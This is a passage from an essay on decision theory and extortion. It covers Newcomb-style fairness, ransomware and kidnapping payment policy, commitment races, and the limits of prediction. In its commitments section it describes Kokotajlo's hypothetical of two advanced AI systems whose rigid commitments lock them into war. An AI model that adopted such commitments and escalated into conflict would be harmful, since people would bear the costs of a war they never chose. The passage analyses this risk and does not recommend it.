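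### What makes a test fair

You can make any decision theory lose by inventing a case that punishes people for following it. omnizoid imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and roving bands who beat up people who follow FDT. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a forum post about FDT's predecessor, timeless decision theory (TDT), gives a similar example in which Omega leaves box B empty whenever it detects a TDT agent. Cases like these are no reason to give up a theory, because nothing the agent does would change how it is treated.

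Schwarz quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, who call a test fair only if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. In terms of policies, this means two agents with the same policy must have the same chance of each outcome, whichever theory led them to it.

This differs slightly from the rule in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, which requires the same payoffs and probabilities for every theory. Taken literally, that rule would exclude Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box are much more likely to find a million than people who take both. That difference is fair because it comes from what they would do. A CDT agent who was nevertheless disposed to take one box would find the million just as often.

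By the same standard, the demon, the waking predictor and Heighn's amended Procreation are all fair. Schwarz's original Procreation isn't, at least as an FDT agent understands it. A childless son of an FDT father probably exists if he follows CDT. But if he follows FDT, his staying childless would mean that his father had too, so the son would not exist.

The unfairness can be hard to spot when a problem refers to a theory only indirectly. In another case from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the two boxes and puts a million in box B if the simulated agent takes one. It then offers everyone the same boxes. A TDT agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, because its choice matches the simulation's. A CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. A TDT agent who took both would get only $1,000, so two agents with the same policy get very different amounts. The post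 nevertheless presents the problem as fair, on the grounds that the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

A commenter tried to remove the favouritism by having Omega toss a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. Omega then treats the theories alike, but the CDT agent still comes out ahead, averaging $501,000 to the TDT agent's $500,000. The CDT agent does well only because the TDT agent takes one box. If the CDT agent also took one box, both would get $1,000,000. Another commenter concluded that the CDT agent makes an expensive mistake and the TDT agent bears most of the cost, which fits these figures.

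A predictor can also reward behaviour in a different problem, for example by giving a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That falls outside the condition, but an agent that expects to meet both predictors can treat the two problems as one larger problem. If both predictors are perfect, taking both boxes earns $1,001,000 and taking one earns $1,000,000, so a UDT agent would take both.

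Schwarz objects that the fairness condition suits FDT too well. Defenders of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz would prefer to compare how theories do across many decision problems, however those problems came about, and selfish CDT agents generally do better on that comparison. The condition excludes demons who punish people for their theory, without favouring FDT by name. But it assumes that an agent's chance of ending up in a situation should count towards its score, which defenders of CDT deny.

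### Value where the agent doesn't exist

The calculations for the demon set the utility of nonexistence to zero. If it has some other utility N, the limit on c/V becomes a limit on c/(V − N), so only the difference in utility between existing and not existing matters. Heighn's ranking of the three outcomes is enough only if the demon is perfect. With a fallible demon, the agent also needs a definite view of how much better it is to exist than not to.

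You might instead leave out the branches where you don't exist, since nothing is good or bad for you there. Payers would then average V − c and refusers V, so refusing would be better however accurate the demon was. Whether you should pay therefore depends entirely on whether those branches count.

A commenter on Heighn's first post in the debate asked how someone who doesn't exist could value existing. Someone replied that a utility function can rank outcomes in which its owner never exists. That seems mathematically right. People who buy life insurance also care about outcomes that don't include them. The timeless sum is well defined once the agent has such a ranking and a prior probability of existing.

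Valuing payment to the demon requires a strange prior. With Omega, you only had to imagine not knowing how the coin landed. Here you have to imagine not knowing whether you would ever exist, and you were never in that position. A parent or designer could calculate the expected utility, because they exist either way, but they would use their own utilities. If they value having flourishing people around, they should want to create people who would pay, but the person they create might care only about the life they actually have.

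A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected that in the amended Procreation, you already exist. To claim that FDT wins, the commenter said, you have to argue that people should care about how many possible branches contain them, which may just be a matter of preference. The post's author replied that if you exist and always choose as your father did, you will have children, so little remains to decide. That reply works only if the match is perfect, because with a 1% chance of a mismatch, you can exist and remain childless.

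Wei Dai partly agreed that preferences are involved. In the comments on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid's first reply to Heighn, he wrote that UDT is incompatible with indexical values, which depend on which person you find yourself to be. A UDT agent may care about some possible versions of itself more than others, but it can't change how much it cares when it learns which one it is. Humans do seem to have indexical values, and Dai said that what to do about this is a big open problem. He didn't think CDT solved it, since a CDT agent able to modify itself would have an incentive to drop both CDT and its indexical values. Heighn disagreed, saying that FDT has no values of its own and works with whatever utility function it is given.

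The waking case avoids most of these difficulties. The sleeper exists whether or not the predictor wakes him, and before falling asleep he could have compared thirty years awake with never waking up. He could have bound himself to pay, and a CDT agent who knew of the scheme in time would have done so. We can therefore value paying at $8,991,000 and refusing at $10,000 without assuming anything about the value of never having existed.

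## Ransoms, and threats that do not depend on your policy

So far we have assumed values for q and r, the chances that a payer and a refuser receive a threat. Real extortionists choose victims by expected gain, so you can often work out q and r from what they stand to gain and lose.

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts the files on a victim's computer so that criminals can demand money for the key. Suppose a gang is thinking about attacking a company. If the company pays, the gang gains G = $1,000. If the company refuses, the gang loses C = $500 in wasted work and extra attention from the police. The company loses D = $1,000 by paying and L = $10,000 by refusing.

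If the gang can predict what the company would do, it attacks only when it expects the company to pay. Then q is nearly 1 and r is the gang's error rate, so never paying is the better policy if the gang is wrong less than about 9% of the time.

### What the standard models assume

*To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts two models of kidnapping to ransomware. It looks for subgame perfect equilibria, outcomes in which every move is the best one available to the player when it is made. A victim whose files are already locked therefore pays if they value the files at more than the ransom. The gang knows this, so it ignores any announcement that the victim will refuse.

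This condition requires the agent to choose each act by its expected utility. A CDT agent satisfies it, but a UDT agent can follow a policy that includes a terrible move if having the policy makes it unlikely that the agent will have to make that move. The models therefore can't show that never paying is a bad policy, because they rule it out by assumption.

They do show how a criminal would choose D. In the model that Cartwright and colleagues take from the economist Reinhard Selten, the victim can offer less than the gang demands. The gang then destroys the files with probability a × (1 − offer/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how aggressive the gang is. If the police never catch anyone, the most profitable demand is

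D = L × a / (1 + a)

When a is 0, the gang can't demand anything, because the victim knows the gang would accept any offer rather than get nothing. When a is 1, the gang can demand half of L. A gang that rejects every counter-offer can demand almost all of L. The gang profits from being disposed to destroy files even when doing so gains it nothing, just as a refuser profits from being disposed to refuse.

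A blackmailer who knows what you stand to lose therefore has little reason to ask for only one dollar. If he demands half of L, never paying is the better policy whenever refusers receive threats less than half as often as payers. Paying becomes better only if he misjudges more than a third of the people he considers.

Criminals may also take the money and fail to return the files. If this happens with probability b, a payer loses D + bL on average after an attack, and never paying is better when

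r / q < D / L + b

With a demand of $1,000 and a loss of $10,000, a 20% chance of losing the files even after paying raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.3. Cartwright and colleagues point out that profit-seeking gangs need a reputation for returning files. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks hurt such gangs by spreading the message that paying was pointless.

### Refusing some of the time

As with mechanical blackmail, a company can often deter the gang without refusing every time. If it pays with probability p, the gang expects to gain pG − (1 − p)C from an attack. This is negative when

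p < C / (G + C)

With G at $1,000 and C at $500, the limit is one third. A company that pays 33% of the time makes attacks unprofitable, as does one that never pays.

A company that sometimes pays loses less when the gang attacks by mistake. A company that always refuses loses $10,000 in each mistaken attack, while one that pays 33% of the time loses $7,030 on average. If the gang mistakenly attacks 1% of the companies it should leave alone, the timeless expected loss is $100 for a company that always refuses and about $70 for one that pays 33% of the time.

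As before, the gang must be able to read the company's odds of paying but unable to foresee whether it will pay on a particular occasion. If the gang can foresee this, it attacks exactly when the company is going to pay. The company then loses $330 on average, compared with almost nothing if it never paid.

A gang that predicts by running one simulation is even worse for the company. The simulated company pays 33% of the time, and the gang attacks whenever it does. If the real company then randomises independently, it usually refuses. Its average loss is 0.33 × $7,030, or about $2,320, which is more than it would lose by always paying. The gang also loses money on these attacks without realising it, because it treats one simulated decision as a firm prediction.

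The company also needs to know the gang's gains and costs. Suppose it thinks a refusal costs the gang $500, but the real figure is $400. The highest rate of payment that still deters the gang is about 29%, so a company that pays 33% of the time is worth attacking. It loses an average of $7,030 per attack because it refuses most of the demands. Paying only 20% of the time would be safer, because it deters any gang that loses more than $250 from a refusal. With a 1% rate of mistaken attacks, this policy costs $82 on average, still less than the $100 for never paying.

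When attacks are very cheap, never paying is only slightly stricter than deterrence requires. If the gang loses $1 when the company refuses and gains $1,000 when it pays, the company must pay less than once in 1,001 attacks to deter it. By the same arithmetic, Cartwright and colleagues find that security software has to stop about 99.9% of attacks to deter such a gang. They report estimates that between 2% and 40% of victims paid the ransom demanded by CryptoLocker, an early and successful ransomware program. Even if only 2% of victims pay a $300 ransom, the gang earns an average of $6 per infected computer, so it profits if infecting one costs less than that.

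### When the other side deserves something

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies the same idea to bargaining, using a rule from Yudkowsky's fiction. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose you think a fair split is $5 each, and the proposer offers you $4 and keeps $6. If you accept with probability slightly below 5/6, you still get $4 most of the time, but the proposer gains slightly less than $5 on average, which is less than a fair offer would earn.

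Here you only have to push the proposer's gain below the fair share, not below zero. If B is what the other side would get by behaving fairly, you should give in with a probability just below

(B + C) / (G + C)

A blackmailer is entitled to nothing, so B is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In Samin's version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, a crash costs each driver 100, and a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each. If a driver has committed to going straight, you can swerve about 97% of the time and he will still do worse on average than if he had cooperated.

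If you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin recommends refusing. This makes sense against someone who responds to your policy, because paying slightly too often is much worse than paying slightly too rarely.

Repeated requests increase the chance that you pay. If a blackmailer can ask five times before he has to act, and you pay with probability 33% each time, he has about an 86% chance of getting his money. To keep the overall chance at 33%, you would have to randomize once and keep to the result. A commenter on Samin's post raised a similar difficulty for bargaining. Someone who can improve an offer after you reject it has a reason to start with a bad one, but if you never consider a second offer, you miss honest deals that new information makes possible.

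### Threat-makers who ignore your policy

Refusing deters a threat-maker only if he can read your policy and changes his behaviour because of it. It gives no protection against someone who threatens everyone, as in the second reading of omnizoid's case.

Much real extortion is closer to this. A gang that emails a million strangers knows almost nothing about any of them, but it cares how many pay overall. Suppose it attacks 1,000 companies and 600 pay. With the same gains and costs as before, it makes an average of $400 per attack. If one of the 600 refuses instead, the gang carries on and that company loses $9,000 more than it would have by paying. If 267 of them refuse, the attacks lose money and the gang has a reason to stop.

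All the companies would be better off if enough of them refused, but each does better by paying, regardless of what the others do. Cartwright and colleagues call these effects on other victims spillovers and argue that governments may have to step in. Timeless evaluation doesn't remove the problem. A UDT agent pays unless its choice is correlated with those of many other companies. An FDT agent might refuse if it thought that at least 267 of the payers were running its own decision procedure, which would be hard to believe of ordinary companies.

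Refusal also fails against someone who would gain by carrying out the threat. In 1984, Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose I say I will do something unless you do as I ask. This is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse only for you. A commenter on Samin's post gives the example of a bank that will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage. The bank would rather have the house than let you live in it for free, so C is negative in the formula, and even a borrower who never pays can't deter the bank.

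Harder cases involve people who have committed themselves to threatening you whatever you do. Samin calls a player with fixed behaviour a stone, and recommends treating stones like anyone else. If you always paid stones, people who wanted your money would commit themselves in the same way.

A commenter objected that you would surely swerve if a boulder rolled towards your car. Samin agreed about natural boulders, but said you shouldn't swerve for one that somebody sent towards you because they expected you to swerve. On this view, the right response depends on how the boulder started rolling, as well as how dangerous it is. This makes sense as a policy, since swerving encourages people to send boulders but doesn't make landslides more likely. But you have to know where the boulder came from, and a victim often can't tell.

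If you can't distinguish the two kinds of threat-maker, the same calculation applies as for James's blackmailer, who sometimes ignored his own prediction. For the company, never paying is better if fewer than 10% of threat-makers are beyond deterrence and the rest read its policy perfectly. Any threat a refuser receives must then come from someone whom refusing could not have deterred. If you could recognise these people, the best policy would be to pay them and refuse everyone else, provided that your policy didn't lead anyone to join them.

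### Commitment races

A threat-maker can copy the refuser's strategy by committing to attack whatever the company does. The table gives the results in dollars.

| | Company always refuses | Company pays if attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gang attacks only companies it expects to pay | gang 0, company 0 | gang +1,000, company −1,000 |
| Gang attacks regardless | gang −500, company −10,000 | gang +1,000, company −1,000 |

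If the company's refusal is fixed and the gang adapts to it, the gang leaves the company alone, but the company pays if it has to adapt to a fixed attack. Each side would therefore like its own choice to be fixed while the other adapts. If both choices are fixed, the gang attacks and the company refuses, which puts them in the bottom left cell, the worst result for both.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how agents might rush to commit before others do. He focuses on "consequentialists" in the narrow sense of agents that consider only the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other will then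 swerve.

Kokotajlo explains that who moves "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other's commitments when it chooses, not on clock time. A blackmailer who predicts your choice makes his own earlier, but if his decision depends on your refusal, you moved first in this sense.

Agents that want to move first have a reason to commit before they have thought things through. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so one can see bullying in a request that the other considers reasonable. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. He says adopting an updateless policy is like making many commitments at once. Soon after learning about the idea, he resolved to be updateless himself, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

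One possible defence is to avoid learning about the other side's commitment. If you play Chicken in a blindfold, your opponent gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, because you can't see it and respond. But if both drivers wear blindfolds and refuse to swerve, they still crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that agents not simulate each other until they have committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the scheme might stop a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

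A commenter on Samin's post argues that the two sides are in symmetric positions. A target wants a policy of not giving in, so that threat-makers will leave it alone, and a threat-maker wants a policy of not backing down, so that targets will pay. The commenter says that targets might cooperate with each other, which would favour refusing, but thinks other factors may favour threat-makers.

Attacking companies regardless of their policies is profitable for the gang only if more than a third of them give in, so the gang would lose money by committing to this against a population of firm refusers. But a single company can't count on being part of such a population. The company also stands to lose $10,000 in a clash, compared with the gang's $500, so the gang might expect it to back down.

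The stipulation that a blackmailer threatens only the people he expects to pay therefore settles the race in the refuser's favour, because it makes the blackmailer the one who adapts. The argument for never paying still works against such a blackmailer, but it doesn't show that blackmailers would choose to adapt.

### Reputation and pride

Even a CDT agent in the company's position would refuse if it expected more than nine further demands of $1,000 after paying the first. Kokotajlo gives the example of a child who won't give a bully lunch money because paying would invite more bullying. He thinks reputation decides most everyday cases like this, but could matter less when the stakes are very high.

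Reputation works through what people learn after you act, whereas the timeless argument needs a threat-maker who could predict what you would do. The two often overlap. A gang that checks whether you paid last time uses your reputation to make a crude prediction, so refusing today lowers your chance of an attack tomorrow, and a record of refusals lowers r.

Schwarz's alternative to UDT and FDT is to make Donald proud enough to prefer refusing. He says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would choose a CDT agent that cares about others. He thinks evolution could have produced cooperation and resistance to blackmail by shaping what people want, without changing how they reason. On this idea, he recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

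Pride would deter a gang only if the company in the example valued it at more than $9,000 and the gang could detect this. Unlike a UDT agent's refusal, a refusal out of pride doesn't depend on why the threat was made. If most gangs attacked everyone, a UDT agent would pay them, while an agent too proud to pay would lose $10,000 every time.

Pride also doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because Omega makes no threat to resent. Schwarz's CDT agent would still take both boxes, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours. His proposal therefore explains why resistance to blackmail could be useful without committing him to the rest of UDT or FDT.

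### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

Governments face hostage-takers repeatedly, so they can build a reputation for refusing. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit to not negotiating. Cartwright and colleagues note that the model allows hostage-takers to benefit from publicity even if nobody pays them. In that case C can be negative, and refusing to pay doesn't deter them.

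Some evidence suggests that concessions do encourage kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, studied kidnappings by terrorists in three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Using a statistical model that looks for points where the rate of kidnapping changes, they estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were 26% to 57%.

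These figures translate very roughly into r and q. If concessions raise the number of kidnappings by 64% to 87%, the rate without concessions is 53% to 61% of the rate with them. Never paying is then better only if D is more than about 53% to 61% of L. For a government, L is mainly the harm to the hostage, and D should include both the ransom and the harm kidnappers do with it. A government that counted only the ransom would probably find D far too small to justify never paying, but one that expected the money to pay for several more murders might not.

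The estimates don't come from an experiment. Terrorist groups growing stronger might win more concessions and also kidnap more people, even if the concessions had no effect on kidnapping. The figures also describe groups of countries, so a single government can't use them to work out how much safer its own citizens would be if it stopped paying.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, published by the think tank New America in 2017, collected cases of Westerners kidnapped by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001 and compared the outcomes by nationality. Citizens of countries that made concessions did not appear to be kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. But among hostages of jihadist groups, about eight in ten from the European Union were freed, compared with about one in four from the United States, which has long had a policy of making no concessions.

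Taken at face value, this is close to the worst case for a refuser. If kidnappers seize Americans about as often as they would if the United States paid, r/q is close to 1, so the policy gives little protection and American hostages suffer L more often. But the comparison is imperfect, because it is hard to know how many citizens of each country were at risk of kidnapping, and governments often keep ransoms secret. Jihadist groups may also have treated Americans worse for political reasons unrelated to US ransom policy.

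In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Brian Michael Jenkins (2018) of the research organisation RAND found little evidence that it does. Such a policy can deter only kidnappers who want a ransom, know their victim's nationality in advance and believe the government will keep its word. It cannot deter someone who grabs whichever foreigner is nearest without knowing where that person is from.

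The American policy is also less absolute than its name suggests. In 2014 the United States released five Taliban prisoners in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured soldier. In 2015 it indicated that it didn't intend to prosecute families who paid ransoms. A kidnapper who studied how Americans behave would not expect them always to refuse. Cartwright and colleagues also cite research by Lee finding that democratic governments are more likely to pay terrorists before elections.

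The kidnapping studies may be less contradictory than they look. Kidnappers could respond to how much money they can make from foreigners in general, without checking each victim's nationality. Concessions would then increase the total number of kidnappings, while citizens of countries that refuse to pay would be about as likely to be taken as anyone else. Governments would face the same problem as the 1,000 companies, where one refuser gains almost nothing but enough refusers together could stop the attacks. The case for governments refusing together would be much stronger than the case for a single government refusing alone.

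### Bans on ransomware payments

A ban on ransom payments is meant to make many potential victims commit to refusing at once. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 passed laws that prohibit state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms. In July 2025, the British government said it intended to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water companies.

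These bans cover only some of a gang's potential victims. A gang that picks targets carefully could avoid public bodies in Florida, which would lower r for them. If a gang instead sent its software everywhere, it would infect them anyway, and they would lose L instead of D. A gang that can sell stolen data when the victim doesn't pay also loses less from a refusal, so C may be small or even negative.

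A ban on paying ransoms could be tested by comparing how often gangs attack similar organisations inside and outside the ban, which would estimate r/q, and how much each group loses per attack. This would be better than counting payments before and after the ban, because payments can fall for other reasons and a ban could encourage victims to hide them. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, reported that 85% of the victims it dealt with paid at the start of 2019 but only about 25% did at the end of 2024, even though most private companies were free to pay throughout that period.

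## Whether such a predictor could exist and be known to exist

Real extortionists mostly guess from a victim's finances or from how similar victims have behaved. The predictors in the thought experiments are much more accurate. Some critics think a perfect predictor makes the story contradictory or leaves the agent nothing to decide. Others doubt that anything physical could predict a person so well, or that the person could have good reason to believe that it could.

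### Perfect and nearly perfect prediction

If a blackmailer never makes mistakes and threatens only people who would pay, the probability that a refuser receives a threat is zero. Strictly speaking, an EDT agent can't calculate the act expected utility of refusing a threat, because it would have to condition on that event. A CDT agent can calculate it, but only by imagining that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

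If the blackmailer sometimes errs, the same sentence describes a rare event. The table shows what happens as his error rate falls when he demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000.

| Error rate | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Refuser's loss once threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $990 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | $999.90 | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| one in a million | almost $1,000 | $1 | $1,000,000 |
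| zero | $1,000 | $0 | never happens |

As the blackmailer's error rate falls to zero, the two averages move smoothly towards their values for a perfect blackmailer, so for judging policies a perfect predictor is just the limiting case. The last column doesn't shrink, because a refuser who is threatened is ruined however rarely this happens. Only when the error rate is exactly zero are no refusers threatened.

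Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the perfect case, that it is a mistake to ask whether the agent should pay, because a correct prediction has already settled what she will do. In their view, you can only ask what kind of agent she is, and she finds that out by seeing what she does. One version of the argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the blackmailer has correctly predicted that she will pay, she can't refuse, so it makes no sense to say that she should refuse.

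This argument would apply even without a predictor. In a deterministic world, the past settles what everyone will do, so the argument would imply that nobody ever has anything to decide. But a chess program's next move also follows from its code and the position on the board, and the program still has to find the move by comparing alternatives. The agent with the letter can likewise refuse in the ordinary sense that nothing would stop her if she preferred to, even if a correct prediction that she will pay implies that she won't refuse.

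The smooth change in the averages is another reason to doubt that a perfect predictor leaves nothing to decide. If it did, a predictor who erred once in a billion cases should leave almost nothing to decide, and it is hard to say what that would mean. People who prefer to ask what kind of agent she is can accept this and treat near-perfect predictors the same way. They are then asking which kind of agent does best, which can be read from the averages. Schwarz asked instead what to do with the letter in your hand. He made his blackmailer fallible, so nobody can dismiss his question as being about an impossible situation.

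### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because it mixes two games. Let y be your choice and g the prediction. You can write their joint probability in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g)

Someone called Fearful uses the first line, where the predictor controls P(g | y), how the prediction depends on the choice, and you control P(y). If the predictor is accurate, you should then take one box. Someone called Realist uses the second line, where the predictor controls P(g) and you control P(y | g), which you can make the same for every prediction. You then gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, whatever the prediction was.

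Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play a game that fixes the predictor's accuracy and, at the same time, one that lets you choose independently of her prediction. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time when you take one box and 99% of the time when you take both. If you could also take both boxes with probability 3/4, independently of the prediction, she would be equally likely to predict "both" whichever you did. Her two success rates would then add up to 100%, so they couldn't both be 99%. The same conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy, even if the "prediction" comes after the choice.

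They conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. It doesn't affect whether the two games conflict, but it still matters within Fearful's game, where taking one box is better only if the predictor is right at least slightly more than half the time. Accuracy matters much more in the case of blackmail.

Fearful compares qD with rL, treating the blackmailer's response to each policy as fixed. Someone who holds the letter and regards the prediction as settled reasons like Realist. This difference explains why neither side can find a mistake in the other's arithmetic. They disagree about which game the person with the letter is playing, and the difference in reasoning doesn't resolve that.

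### Agents who do the opposite

You can defeat some predictors by doing the opposite of whatever they announce. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. If you feed it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box is deterministic and easy to build, but nobody can predict it correctly if they have to tell it their prediction.

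The box flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green" and green when someone feeds it "red", so any prediction it receives will be wrong. Knowing more about the box or calculating faster doesn't help. A bystander who sees what the box was fed can still predict it easily, as long as they don't feed it their own prediction.

Announced predictions don't always fail. If the box did what was predicted instead of the opposite, every announcement would come true. Syrakos argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that the puzzle shows only that you can't predict something while acting to disprove your own prediction.

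In Newcomb's original problem, the predictor hides her prediction inside a closed box, so the agent can't learn it and defy it. A blackmail letter, however, reveals that the blackmailer expects you to pay, and a contrarian who hates being predicted would refuse for that reason alone. But the blackmailer only needs to know how the contrarian would respond to a letter. Since the contrarian would refuse, the blackmailer sends no letter, as with any other refuser, and the contrarian never hears a prediction to defy.

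As with the contrary agent in Bomb, the predictor only has to be right about a hypothetical choice. With transparent boxes, a contrarian who would take both if box B were full finds it empty, takes only box B and gets nothing.

Hiding the prediction helps only if the agent can't work it out. Ismael notes that Michael Scriven, whose 1965 paper started much of this debate, considered a device with the same information as the predictor, which simulates the predictor's calculation and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The outcome then depends partly on who can calculate faster. A reliable predictor therefore has to model the agent better than the agent can model the predictor. This is easy to imagine for Omega but harder to imagine between two equally capable agents.

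### Predictors inside the world they predict

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the entire future from them. If the universe is deterministic, an observer outside it could do this. The box with two lights would not be a problem for that observer, because the prediction would never enter the universe. But a blackmailer is part of the universe, so his predictions can affect the events they are about.

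*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that no "inference device" can predict everything without error. The term covers anything that observes, predicts or remembers. The device's settings and answers are facts about the same universe that its questions concern. The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any particular laws of physics, and it would apply even to a machine that could solve problems no ordinary computer can.

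The basic idea resembles the box with two lights, except that the predictor defeats itself. Suppose someone asks Laplace today whether, at noon tomorrow, he will be thinking of some answer other than "yes" to this very question. If he is thinking "yes" at noon, the correct answer was no, and if he is thinking "no", the correct answer was yes. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) explains why Laplace can't escape by building a second predictor to handle the question that defeats the first, and an overseer to send each question to whichever predictor can answer it. Laplace and his helpers together form one larger device, and the theorem applies to that device too.

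A blackmailer only has to predict whether certain people would pay, not answer every question, and nothing in the theorem implies that he must get this wrong. Wolpert and Benford accept that the theorem doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem. Wolpert also proves that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device", his counterpart to a computer that can run any program. A blackmailer and his victim therefore can't both be one, but the blackmailer doesn't need that much power.

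Ismael gives a different reason why nobody inside the universe could make the predictions Laplace imagined. To be certain what you will do an hour from now, a predictor standing next to you would have to know about everything that could reach you by then, including events happening now up to a light-hour (about a billion kilometres) away. Because nothing travels faster than light, information about most of those events hasn't reached the predictor yet. Certainty is also impossible in Newton's physics, which has no such speed limit, because however many past events the predictor knows about, some further object could still change what happens next. The predictor would also have to know that it had left nothing out, and no amount of collecting facts from inside the universe can show that.

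This rules out certainty, but distant events hardly ever affect whether someone pays a ransom, so Ismael's argument does not rule out a blackmailer who is wrong 1% of the time. It is a bigger problem for the predictor in Bomb, who died long before the choice. If unforeseeable events changed what people did even once in a billion trillion cases, her error rate would be a thousand times higher than MacAskill stipulates.

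The most direct way to predict a person would be to copy their brain and watch the copy. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what would have to be true for a perfect copy to be impossible even in principle. He thinks listing practical difficulties isn't enough, because someone might overcome them in a million years.

Aaronson answers that brains would have to depend on what he calls freebits. These are tiny, unknown physical details to which nobody can assign probabilities, and which chaotic processes in the brain amplify until they affect what a person does. Before they are amplified, they would have to exist in quantum states, since a machine could otherwise copy them without disturbing them. Our ignorance of them would also have to go back to the early universe, because otherwise someone could learn about them by monitoring where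 they came from. Aaronson admits that this is "a tall order".

Even if brains work this way, a good predictor could exist. Freebits would rule out a perfect copy, but an imperfect copy might make the same choice nearly every time, especially when the person has a strong view about blackmail. Freebits would protect someone from prediction only if they affected this particular decision reasonably often.

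These arguments rule out predictors that know everything or are never wrong, and they cast doubt on predictors with extremely small error rates. They don't rule out a blackmailer who is wrong 1% of the time, demands $1,000 and threatens a $10,000 loss, and never paying is the better policy against him.

### People compared with programs

People are somewhat predictable even when they try not to be. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponent's moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

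The program won about 62% of the rounds that weren't ties, so the 61% figure isn't the share of moves it predicted. If a third of all rounds were ties, as with random play, it won about 41% of all rounds, compared with 33% for guessing. This is only one game, and the players were trying to be unpredictable, which people facing a ransom demand usually aren't. But the program had seen each opponent's earlier moves, while a blackmailer may know much less about how his victim handles threats.

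If a predictor were right 62% of the time about a choice between two options, one-boxing would be the better policy in Newcomb's problem and paying would be the better policy in counterfactual mugging. But when a blackmailer threatens a loss ten times the demand, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer predicts correctly at least 91% of the time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a predictor needs only modest accuracy to take money from a CDT agent. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and she is right 75% of the time. A buyer who takes a box therefore finds $3 only 25% of the time and loses 25 cents on average.

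A CDT agent buys one anyway. It treats the contents as fixed and knows that at least one box has money in it, so it must think one of them is at least 50% likely to hold $3. It therefore expects that box to be worth at least $1.50. If the seller were right only 60% of the time, she could put in $2.25 instead of $3. The agent would still value one of the boxes at $1.12 or more, and would lose 10 cents on average by buying it.

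Tossing a coin doesn't protect a CDT agent from a seller who can see it reach for the coin, because she can take the money out of both boxes whenever it does. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so the agent doesn't toss it and loses money as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a CDT agent has to be completely unpredictable to be safe from such offers.

Anyone who has a deterministic computer program's source code can predict what it will do by running it. The run has to start from the same memory and receive exactly the same input, including every word of the blackmail letter. Only a fault in the machine can then make the prediction wrong. If the program uses random numbers from its hardware, repeated runs reveal only how often it pays. Oesterheld and Conitzer think someone could in principle predict any other deterministic agent by making an atom-by-atom copy of it.

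Prediction can also fail when both sides are programs that can read each other's code. If the blackmailer's program runs the victim's program to check whether the victim would pay, and the victim's program runs the blackmailer's to check how it picks its targets, neither ever finishes.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz found a simple way around this for the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other's code. His program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching, because it defects against any different program.

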